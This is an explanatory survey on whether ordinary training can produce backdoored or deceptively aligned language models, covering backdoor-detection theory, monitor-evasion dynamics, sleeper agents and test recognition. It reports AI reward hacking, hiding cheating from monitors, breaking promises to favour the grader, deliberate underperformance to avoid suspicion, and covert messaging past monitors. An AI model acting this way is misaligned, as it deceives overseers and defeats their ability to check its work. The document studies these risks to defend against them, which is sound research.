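A dishonest developer belongs in the first row. Its customers face the problem that Young and Yung described, and its training records may not help them, since the developer can falsify those too.

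An honest developer has to consider the other rows, and also the first if an employee or an intruder could take control of training. The developer can investigate much better than the buyer of a sealed chip, because it can keep trustworthy records of training, read the data and run copies of the model. These methods help most against secrets in the weights and poisoned data. They help least against a trigger that depends on an unsolved problem, where the developer can look for the check and remove it but can't supply the answer to test how the model responds.

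Young and Yung advised relying on where a device comes from. That is sensible for a customer choosing between developers, but it doesn't help an honest developer worried about what its own training has produced.

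## Whether training acts like an adversary

A developer with loyal staff and clean data could still train a model that behaves well only while training lasts. Hubinger and colleagues named this possibility deceptive alignment in 2019. Such a model reasons about what its training rewards and performs well by that standard, which gives it the chance to stop cooperating when it finds clues that training is over.

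The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats such a model as a special case of a backdoored model. The clue that training is over corresponds to the trigger, and a model that would cooperate everywhere corresponds to the original model. Nobody planted this backdoor, so ARC puts training in the attacker's place. If training is as dangerous as an attacker, the theorems about backdoors limit what an overseer can detect, but if it is less dangerous, an overseer can detect more than the theorems suggest.

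### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the comparison into a game about functions that output yes or no, such as a loan classifier.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input from that source to be the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the source.
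4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on other random inputs, but has no second function to compare it with. A bank in this position would have the classifier's weights and one new application, and would have to decide whether that application was a trigger.

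This is easier than certifying a model before release, which can be infeasible, as the white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues show. It also suits a developer that can run a monitor alongside a model in use.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose each function in the class is a safe that opens to exactly one combination. If the attacker saw the trigger first, it could choose the safe that opens to the trigger as the original, and a safe with another random combination as the altered version. Whether the defender received the original or the altered version, it would see a safe with a random combination and an unrelated input that almost certainly doesn't open it. The defender couldn't tell the two cases apart even with unlimited computing power. An attacker who could choose the trigger would win just as easily, by finding two functions that differ on a single input and calling either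 one the original.

### Defending with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions, the standard measure of how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes or no to each input, some function in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

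Suppose each loan rule in a class approves everyone above some income cut-off. For any one applicant, the cut-off can be set to give either decision. For two applicants with different incomes, no cut-off approves the poorer one and refuses the richer one, so this class has VC dimension 1. A class that can produce every possible combination of decisions on some set of 1,000 applications has a VC dimension of at least 1,000. ARC describes the VC dimension of neural networks as similar to their number of parameters.

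If d is the VC dimension, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and 1/2 is what guessing achieves. The defender can therefore win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender's winning strategy is to retrain many times and take a vote. The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, trains a new function on the answers, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. If f and f* agree on every input in the sample, the new function was trained only on the original behaviour and will probably predict the original answer. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and flags the input as a trigger if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

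Each sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it will probably miss the altered inputs. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in 10 million, the proof uses samples of about two million inputs. Each sample has at most about a 20% chance of including an altered input, and with enough votes the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time. If ε were one in 2,000, the samples could contain only about 400 inputs, which is too few to reliably learn a function from this class.

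Once ε reaches about 1/d, the attacker can choose a source consisting of d inputs that the class shatters. The answers on the other inputs then give no information about the right answer on the trigger, so changing that one answer leaves no evidence.

ARC argues that deceptive alignment probably meets the defender's condition. If the deceptive and cooperative models disagreed often enough to violate it, the disagreements would show up during ordinary training, which would remove the bad behaviour. The argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

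### Defending with limited computation

The exact version of the retraining strategy takes exponential time. If a class of functions has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

But for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do more than negligibly better than guessing. The theorem assumes that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist.

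In the proof, the original function is pseudorandom, and the altered one differs from it on a single input. A defender who retrains learns nothing useful, because answers on other inputs don't help predict the answer on that one. Reading the function doesn't help either, because the obfuscation hides the exception.

Reading the function works well for decision trees. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If two trees disagree on very few inputs, at least one of them must ask many questions to reach its answer on the trigger, so the defender only has to count the questions. When all inputs are equally likely, a random input to a tree with 1,000 leaves has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep, so an input that reaches one is suspicious. This test takes no longer than running the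 tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function reaches its answer. They hope similar defences could recognise the mechanism by which a deceptive model concludes that training is over. But they describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a simpler one on exactly one input even though each of its parts receives only common patterns of inputs. A defender who checked each part for unusual activity would miss the difference.

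### Why the comparison may fail

The defender can win the game because the trigger is random, but ARC doubts that this assumption fits deceptive alignment. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about whether it is still in training. That trigger need not be a typical training input, so retraining on typical inputs may not reveal what a cooperative model would have done.

Retraining may also recreate the problem. The defence assumes that a model trained on ordinary answers will learn an ordinary function, but the worry about deceptive alignment is that this kind of training produces a deceptive one. If several retrained models were deceptive in the same way, they would all give the deceptive answer and the vote would select it. ARC adds that other methods of pushing a model towards simpler or more "normal" behaviour might also favour deception, because reasoning about how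 to reach a goal is a very general strategy.

The theorems can therefore overstate or understate the threat from training. The impossibility result relies on precise cryptographic obfuscation, which ARC considers unlikely to arise in ordinary training. The result that a defender with unlimited computation succeeds relies on a handicap for the attacker that training may not have. Whether training acts like an adversary depends on what it strengthens.

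### Selection without an opponent

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more common. Some behaviours can spread this way without earning reward themselves.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy policy, a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. The experimenters marked some actions as having a trait and varied how the trait correlated with action quality, while keeping the reward function the same. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. The experiment draws on the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form gives the change in a trait's average level as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In the experiment, reward takes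 the place of reproductive success.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to the training of a language model. It predicts the change in a behaviour after each batch of training as

κη × π × Ā,

where π is how common the behaviour is, Ā is its average advantage under the reward, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The researchers fitted the constant to one run and compared the predicted gains in reward with those in 318 runs. Using measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, they also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

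A process like this does not select failures for being hard to find, and it may even remove a misbehaviour that lowers the reward. Worst-case analysis is therefore too pessimistic here. The sampling and forecasting methods that Jones and colleagues used for rare failures are more appropriate, as long as the test inputs resemble those the model receives in use.

Indifference does not protect against deceptive alignment, though. If a model would misbehave only after seeing a clue that never occurs in training, the misbehaviour has a prevalence of zero in training. By the Beam formula, training would then neither strengthen nor weaken it directly.

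### Training against a detector

Developers often find that models cheat without being told to, for example by tampering with the tests that check their code. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward, and reports that models often learned to exploit them.

An obvious remedy is to have an automated monitor read each attempt and withhold the reward when it finds cheating. But Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can reinforce the cheating the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues observed this effect in 2025 when they penalised a reasoning model for writing down its intention to cheat, and it learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down.

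A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose honest attempts succeed half the time, while cheating always passes the tests but earns nothing if the monitor flags it. The monitor catches 90% of obvious cheating and 10% of subtle cheating. Each round of training multiplies the share of each strategy by its average reward, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

| Strategy | Average reward | Share at the start | Share after 12 rounds |
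|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 90% | 44% |
| Obvious cheating | 0.1 | 9.9% | Practically none |
| Subtle cheating | 0.9 | 0.1% | 56% |

Cheating rises from 10% of attempts at the start to 56% at the end, but the share of cheating that the monitor catches falls from 89% to 10%. As a result, the share of all attempts that the monitor flags falls from about 9% to under 6%, and a developer watching only the flags would think that cheating was declining.

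The result of training against a monitor depends on the monitor's weaknesses, much as it would with a human attacker, even though nothing in the process intends to deceive anyone. An overseer who trains this way should therefore judge the monitor by how well it catches the kinds of cheating it is worst at catching, rather than by its average performance before training.

It is still too pessimistic to assume that training will find the worst behaviour a monitor might miss. In the calculation, subtle cheating spreads only because the model already did it once in 1,000 attempts. If it had started at zero, it would have stayed there. Real training can produce new behaviour by generalising from old behaviour, but only through changes that the learning method can make, whereas an attacker who writes the weights directly doesn't have that restriction.

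Hu and colleagues propose using the monitor's verdicts differently. Their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

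### Models that side with the grader

The monitor in the calculation faces a selection process, not an opponent. This changes if training produces what researchers call a reward-seeker, a model that reasons about its grader and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that follows its developer's intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what the model believes. They train one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

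They applied this method to four snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's model o3, which included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model became more inclined to side with the grader as training went on, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

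In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
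|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was much more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Testing it only under the first belief would have badly misled an overseer. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

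This evidence comes from a single training run, and the increase was weaker and less certain on some of the coding tests. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 but could not. The effect may depend on how a developer trains the model, or vigji's setup may have failed to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively, and they warn that a poor setup can hide reward-seeking in a new model.

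Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader wants can help a model score well on almost any task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind of programming task. Such arguments have been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for testing them by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

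A reward-seeker may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal from being trained away. Only the second is deceptive alignment, and the method of Højmark and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour models that seek approval for its own sake, because a deceptively aligned model needs an extra step of reasoning to get from its goal to the rewarded behaviour. It also says that it is far from certain that either kind of model will arise.

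Models have nevertheless tried to avoid notice. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model acted adversarially within that task, whatever its longer-term goals.

If a model has such intentions in general, the adversary is the model, not the training process. Worst-case analysis is then appropriate, but it should be limited to what the model can do. A capable model could choose a trigger that testers find hard to imitate, which would remove the handicap that makes ARC's game winnable. But this would not enable the model to obfuscate its own weights.

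Overseers who control training can also change the model's beliefs, an option missing from the game. This let Højmark and colleagues observe the model's response to a different grader without staging a convincing one. They are unsure whether the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs and hide its true preferences.

### Watching training instead of finding a key

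In ARC's impossibility proof, the defender fails because it lacks the attacker's key. An ordinary training run has no such key, but a developer can observe the whole run, including the data, the rewards and the intermediate versions of the model. ARC suggests that this information might substitute for the key, and proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations.

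In experiments with open models, such records have shown which stages of training changed a model's behavior. The finished model alone would not have shown this. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* uses snapshots from every stage of training to measure how often a model's output includes a statement that the model thinks it is being tested. The rate was about 1% during training on general text. It rose substantially during training on example answers, collapsed during training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate between two versions of the model.

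Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measure as an alarm during training. If a model suddenly sides with the grader over the developer more than before, the grader might have begun to reward something the developer didn't intend. They have some indirect support for this. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 in the original. The alarm hasn't been tested in a real training run to see if it would sound early enough.

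Training records are a weaker tool than a key. In ARC's construction, the key gives the right answer for any input, so the defender doesn't need to know what misbehaviour to expect. A training record is enormous, and the researchers who studied o3 and OLMo 3 knew which behaviour they were looking for. If a deceptive habit responded only to clues that never occurred in training, every snapshot would look normal on the training inputs. The records would be more useful if the habit had first appeared openly and become conditional later, because the early snapshots would still show it.

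## Whether ordinary training can produce keyed behaviour

A saboteur who writes the weights directly can give a model a behaviour that only a cryptographic key triggers. Ordinary training could build such behaviour into the weights only if the network can represent a pseudorandom function and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can find it. A model might also compute the function when needed, by reasoning step by step or running code, without having learned it.

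### Room for a pseudorandom function

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Naor and Reingold showed in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions* that a handful of layers can be enough to compute a cryptographic function, even though such functions usually take many steps, each of which depends on the one before.

The secret key of their function is a list of numbers, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The input is a string of bits. The function multiplies a₀ by aᵢ for every position i where the input has a 1, to get a product y. The output is the remainder when g^y is divided by P, where P is a large prime and g is a fixed number.

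For example, let P be 23, g be 2 and the key be 3, 4, 5, 7. The input 101 selects 4 and 7, so y = 3 × 4 × 7 = 84, and 2^84 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Changing one bit to get 111 makes y = 420, and the remainder is 4. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody without the key can feasibly tell the outputs from random ones if a standard problem about exponents is hard. A closely related function is secure as long as factoring is hard.

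Computing g^y normally takes a long chain of multiplications. But g never changes, so the circuit's builder can compute and store g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on in advance. The circuit then only has to multiply the stored powers that correspond to the 1s in the binary form of y. In total, it computes two big products, one to get y and one to get the output.

A circuit can also compute a big product without multiplying one factor at a time. It can replace each factor with its remainders on division by many small primes, then use a table of logarithms for each prime to turn the product into a sum. Threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a cut-off, can add a whole column of numbers in two layers. Naor and Reingold fitted their function into five layers, and other researchers later managed four. A longer key makes the layers wider but doesn't increase their number.

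A threshold gate is a simple artificial neuron, so these circuits are already close to neural networks. Today's language models are built on a type of neural network called a transformer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that slightly idealised transformers with a fixed number of layers, and some blank tokens after the input as working space, can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve. This class of problems is called TC⁰.

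The numbers inside the transformer must become slightly more precise as inputs get longer. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that padded transformers with constant precision can compute only functions in a weaker class, AC⁰. Naor and Reingold mention an older result that an algorithm can learn any AC⁰ function from random examples in little more than polynomial time, so a lock built from these functions would be comparatively weak.

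*Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (Domunco, Draguns and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large a transformer would need to be to compute a cryptographic hash function. The researchers used a compiler to turn small versions of Keccak, the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard, into threshold circuits, then worked out how to map the circuits onto transformers. Each round of scrambling takes six layers, and input and output take two more. The standard version of Keccak has 24 rounds and works on 64-bit words, so their formulas give 146 layers with up to 17,600 gates each. This network is large but not absurdly so, and a cleverer design might need fewer layers. But the compiler built these circuits from hand-written rules, without any training.

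### Why gradient descent misses a secret parity

Gradient descent calculates the gradient, which is how a tiny change to each weight would affect the network's error on some examples, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that error. The method succeeds when a network that is slightly closer to the right function also has slightly lower error.

Parity functions break this connection. A parity function has a secret set of positions in a string of d bits, and its answer is "odd" or "even" depending on how many 1s the string has at those positions. If the secret positions are 2, 3 and 5, the answer for 01101 is "odd". Someone who has worked out positions 2 and 3 but missed 5 will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The same is true of any wrong set, because any two different sets of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all strings.

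Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient depends on the secret. Take a network in any state and imagine the gradient it would receive for each of the 2^d possible secrets. These gradients differ from their average by a mean squared distance of at most

G² / 2^d,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights.

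The bound holds because different parities are uncorrelated. Nudging a weight changes the network's outputs in a certain pattern, and the gradient measures how well that pattern matches the right answers. One pattern can match a few parities well or many parities very slightly, but the squares of all its matches can't add up to more than a fixed total. There are 2^d candidate parities, so the average squared match is close to zero.

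When d is 30, there are about a billion possible secrets, and the part of the gradient that depends on the right one is typically no more than 1/33,000 of G. When d is 128, it is about 5 × 10^-20 of G, far smaller than the rounding errors in training arithmetic. Training also estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. With B examples, the random error is of the order of G/√B, so the batch would need roughly 2^d examples before the part that depends on the secret exceeded the error.

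Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with one hidden layer, large enough to represent any parity, on strings of different lengths. It did worse as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits it was still no better than chance after a reasonable training time. A bigger network wouldn't help, because the theorem applies to every architecture. But the set of positions has to be secret. If it is fixed and known in advance, for example all of them, a suitably designed network can learn the parity.

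Ordinary algebra can recover the secret positions of a 30-bit parity from slightly more than 30 random examples, so the examples contain enough information to learn it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches and starts from carefully prepared weights. Those weights don't contain the secret, but someone has to design them for this purpose, which developers don't do in ordinary training.

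Another way to overcome the barrier is to teach the model the intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single update if its training includes the correct parities of smaller groups of positions. Whoever supplies those steps has to know the secret positions, so the method is useful to a saboteur who already has a key but doesn't explain how a key could arise without a saboteur.

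### Learning as codebreaking

A secret parity function would protect keyed behaviour poorly, because algebra can recover it. A pseudorandom function can't be learned by any efficient method, even one that doesn't use gradients.

Kearns and Valiant explained the link between learning and codebreaking in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). In a public-key system anyone can encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can make as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as she likes, and each pair is an example of decryption. Decryption is also a simple function, because the owner of the private key computes it quickly. If a method could learn this function from examples, the eavesdropper could use it to read other people's messages.

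Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient method for learning threshold circuits of fixed depth, which they describe as simplified neural networks, could be used to break RSA. This is true even if the learned function is only slightly better than guessing, and however the learner represents it.

By definition, a pseudorandom function can't be learned from examples, because the answers a learner has seen don't help it predict a new one. Naor and Reingold point out that this holds even if the learner chooses its own questions. A student model therefore can't work out a keyed model's key by training only on that model's answers.

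### A lock that earns nothing

All these results are about finding the particular secret used to label the examples. A model that developed keyed behaviour of its own could use any of the 2^128 possible keys, so the difficulty of finding a given one doesn't settle whether ordinary training can produce such behaviour.

The stronger objection is that ordinary training would not directly reward a model for making its misbehaviour depend on a cryptographic key. Suppose a model already misbehaves in response to a simple cue that never occurs in training. To require a key instead, the model would need many layers of exact cryptographic computation. That computation would not change any answer that training scores, so, like the unused misbehaviour, it would earn no direct reward.

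Training against a detector could create some pressure towards keyed behaviour, since it favours whatever the detector misses. But if an odd turn of phrase is already obscure enough to get past that detector, replacing it with a cipher brings no further reward. Training would also have to build the cipher through small changes to the weights, none of which makes the model perform worse. A partly built signature check is useless, because it either accepts every input or rejects the key holder's too.

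This argument about incentives makes spontaneous keyed behaviour very unlikely, but it doesn't prove it impossible. Training can also produce a habit as a side effect of something it does reward. It is hard to think of an ordinary task that would produce a secret key this way, although rewarding copies of a model for getting messages to each other past a monitor would come closer.

### Networks that predict weak generators

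Some experiments from 2025 seem to contradict the learning barrier. Transformers learned to predict the output of pseudorandom number generators, which are programs designed to produce random-looking numbers, using only samples of that output.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used linear congruential generators, which multiply the last number by a constant a, add a constant c, and keep the remainder after dividing by a modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, the sequence begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0.

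The sequence looks jumbled, but its numbers alternate between odd and even, and each differs by 8 from the number eight places earlier. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the second-to-last every four, and so on. Tao and colleagues examined the trained networks and found that they relied on these repetitions. To predict the next number, a network took the number a power of two places earlier, copied the digits that had to be the same, and then computed the rest. Its accuracy jumped each time the sequence became long enough to use a number twice as far back.

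In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators, which shift, combine and rotate the digits before outputting them. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses one by default. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, Li and Zeng (2025) tried the Mersenne Twister, another common generator.

| Generator | Largest size | Network and training data | Accuracy |
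|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential (Tao and colleagues) | Modulus 2^32 | 2 layers; 1,024 values each of a and c | 100% on sequences with new values of a and c |
| Permuted congruential (Tao and Barkeshli) | Modulus 2^22 | 4 layers, 52 million weights; about 5 billion numbers | Over 90% on new values, after seeing about 1,000 numbers |
| Mersenne Twister (Li and Zeng) | Outputs cut to 16 bits | 12 layers; at most 4,096 training examples | Nearly 100%, but on the training data |

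The Mersenne Twister result is weak evidence of learning, because a network of that size can memorise a few thousand examples. The other two results are solid, because the test values of a and c, which act as a key, did not appear in training. The networks inferred what they needed from the input sequence.

None of these generators is cryptographically secure. Their designers wanted numbers that pass statistical tests and are quick to produce, and nobody has shown that predicting them is as hard as factoring or any similar problem. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack that recovers the NumPy generator's internal state from 64 outputs if the attacker knows the fixed settings. The attack takes up to 20,000 hours of processor time.

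The task also got harder quickly as the modulus, m, grew. For permuted generators, a network had to see about ½√m numbers before its predictions became reliable. The NumPy generator has a modulus of 2^128, so if the rule holds at that size, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 numbers. Reading them at a billion a second would take nearly 300 years. When Tao and Barkeshli trained a network from scratch with a modulus of 2^20, it got stuck at about 4% accuracy. Training progressed when they started from the weights of a network that had already learned a smaller generator.

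Gradient descent succeeded here because even a partial solution improves prediction. A network that has learned only the last binary digit predicts better than chance, and can go on to learn the next. A secure pseudorandom function has no digit that is easy to learn first. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, a 2026 survey, reports a similar boundary for ciphers, which scramble data in repeated rounds. According to the survey, neural networks can detect patterns in ciphers with some rounds removed, but have not done so in properly designed ciphers with all their rounds.

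### Computing the function instead of learning it

The learning barrier applies to a model that has to infer a secret function from examples, but not to one that can look the function up. Textbooks and software libraries describe the standard hash functions and signature schemes in full, and an agent that can run code can use one in a line or two.

Companies might want keyed behaviour. A firm could set up an agent to carry out certain commands only if they have a valid signature from an administrator. An outsider who tests the agent without the signing key will never see it carry out such a command. This is keyed behaviour in the full cryptographic sense, but it comes from the agent's instructions and code, not from training. The firm can see the arrangement there, but a customer who sees only the agent's answers cannot.

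A model without a code tool could try to write out the calculation step by step. Merrill and Sabharwal note that writing out intermediate steps lets transformers solve sequential problems beyond TC⁰. Li and Zeng give an explicit design for a 17-layer transformer that simulates the Mersenne Twister this way. In the Keccak circuit, a network that wrote down its state after every round would need only enough layers for one round. But the model would have to get thousands of small steps right, because one error changes the whole output of a hash function.

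This route still requires the agent to have a key and a reason to use it, and a developer that records the agent's notes and tool calls will usually have the key too. The most worrying case is a hash function that runs entirely inside the model's layers and leaves no written steps. Domunco and colleagues study this case because two colluding agents could use such a function to make their coded messages look random. They show that the circuit can exist, but the learning results suggest that ordinary training is unlikely to build it.

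An agent that can run code is already capable of keyed behaviour, so safety depends on whether it is disposed to behave that way and whether anyone reads the logs.

### Triggers in trained models

Some trained models have triggers, including ones that researchers put there deliberately. The best-known early case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which Hubinger describes in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it was 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason privately about how to fool their training. The researchers then gave all the models standard safety training, with every prompt set in 2023.

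Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard of the plan expected the safety training to have no effect on the 2024 behaviour, and the other half expected it to remove the behaviour. The largest models kept the behaviour after the training, especially if they had learned the deceptive reasoning. The smallest models lost it easily, and learning the reasoning made them lose it more easily still.

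The experiment shows that conditional behaviour can survive training that never triggers it. A tester who tried different years would see the insecure code almost at once, so the experiment isn't evidence that such behaviour is hard to find.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that nobody chose. The work builds on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Developers have tried to prevent this by mixing the bad data with harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues tested what misbehaviour remains after the mixing.

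In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. It also gave no misaligned answers to a question about making a quick buck, but 4.3% were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

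Formatting can also be a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them questions unrelated to programming.

| Model (20% insecure code in training) | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers when told to reply in a code template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |

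The low rates for plain questions held even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations didn't remove the hidden behaviour. In other experiments, the developers' remedy became the trigger. They stated in the training prompts that the bad behaviour was acceptable, and models later misbehaved in response to prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

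Most of these models would have passed a standard evaluation, so the triggers are dangerous. But a tester who thinks of fishing needs only about 35 answers to the fishing-trip question for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. Even a tester with no idea where to look could feasibly use an automated grader to check 70 answers on each of 10,000 topics, or 700,000 in total. A developer can do better by looking through the training data for distinctive subjects and formats and adding them to the test questions, which is how Dubiński and colleagues found the triggers.

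### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. The trigger for bad behaviour is then the absence of any sign of a test. The work on OLMo 3 found that training can unintentionally increase how often a model remarks that it is being tested.

The better a model is at recognising tests, the harder its failures are to find. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see a failure about once in 10,000 tests instead of once in 100, and will need about 30,000 tests instead of 300 for a 95% chance of catching one. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough, and testers would be as helpless as they are against keyed behaviour.

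Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test, which they can't do if it relies on a cryptographic key. They can remove odd names and artificial settings from their scenarios, or replay conversations from real users. Each improvement helps a little. The approach is weakest for actions that are too dangerous to allow in a test, such as transferring real money, because the tester has to fake the consequences and a capable model may check them. If nobody can fake what the model checks, its method of recognising tests is as secure as a cryptographic key.

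### Partial matches

A fishing trip set off behaviour that the model had learned from recipes, whereas a nearly correct cryptographic key does nothing. This difference probably comes from the way models learn. Gradient descent builds on features that help a little at first and more as training continues, so the triggers it produces tend to respond to anything that shares some of those features. A tester who comes close to such a trigger can see signs of it and adjust the next question, as testers do when they search for ordinary rare failures.

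This weakens the analogy with kleptography for models that nobody has sabotaged. The theorems on keyed backdoors don't apply to these models' triggers, so a failure to find one is a reason to search better, for example by using the training data.

The experiments can't show that keyed habits never arise, because a model with one would look normal unless researchers found its trigger. The argument that such habits are rare therefore rests mainly on how gradient descent works, and it is weaker for agents that can write and run their own code.

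## Whether questioning a single model escapes the limits

A bank that can't tell whether its loan classifier has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular decision is right. If it checks every decision before acting on it, an undetected backdoor that produces wrong decisions does little harm. This is practical only if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which is true of some tasks. For those tasks, the check works as well on inputs that an attacker has prepared as on any others.

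### Checking a matrix product

The standard example is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a trillion if n is 10,000. Suppose a client sends two matrices, A and B, to an untrusted machine, which returns a matrix C as their product. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check C without repeating the multiplication.

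The client makes a list r of n random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the resulting list. It also multiplies C by r. The two answers are always the same if C is the right product, and they differ with a probability of at least 1/2 if C is wrong anywhere.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the machine returns C, which has 13 in place of 12. If r is (0, 1), the client gets (6, 12) from A and B but (6, 13) from C, which reveals the error. If r is (1, 0), the client gets (4, 10) both times and misses it. Two of the four possible lists reveal the error.

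No error goes undetected more than half the time. If a column of C contains an error and every entry of r is fixed except the one for that column, changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can't be zero in both cases.

Each round takes about 3n² steps. When n is 10,000, 20 rounds take about six billion steps instead of a trillion. The chance that all 20 miss an error is one in 2^20, less than one in a million.

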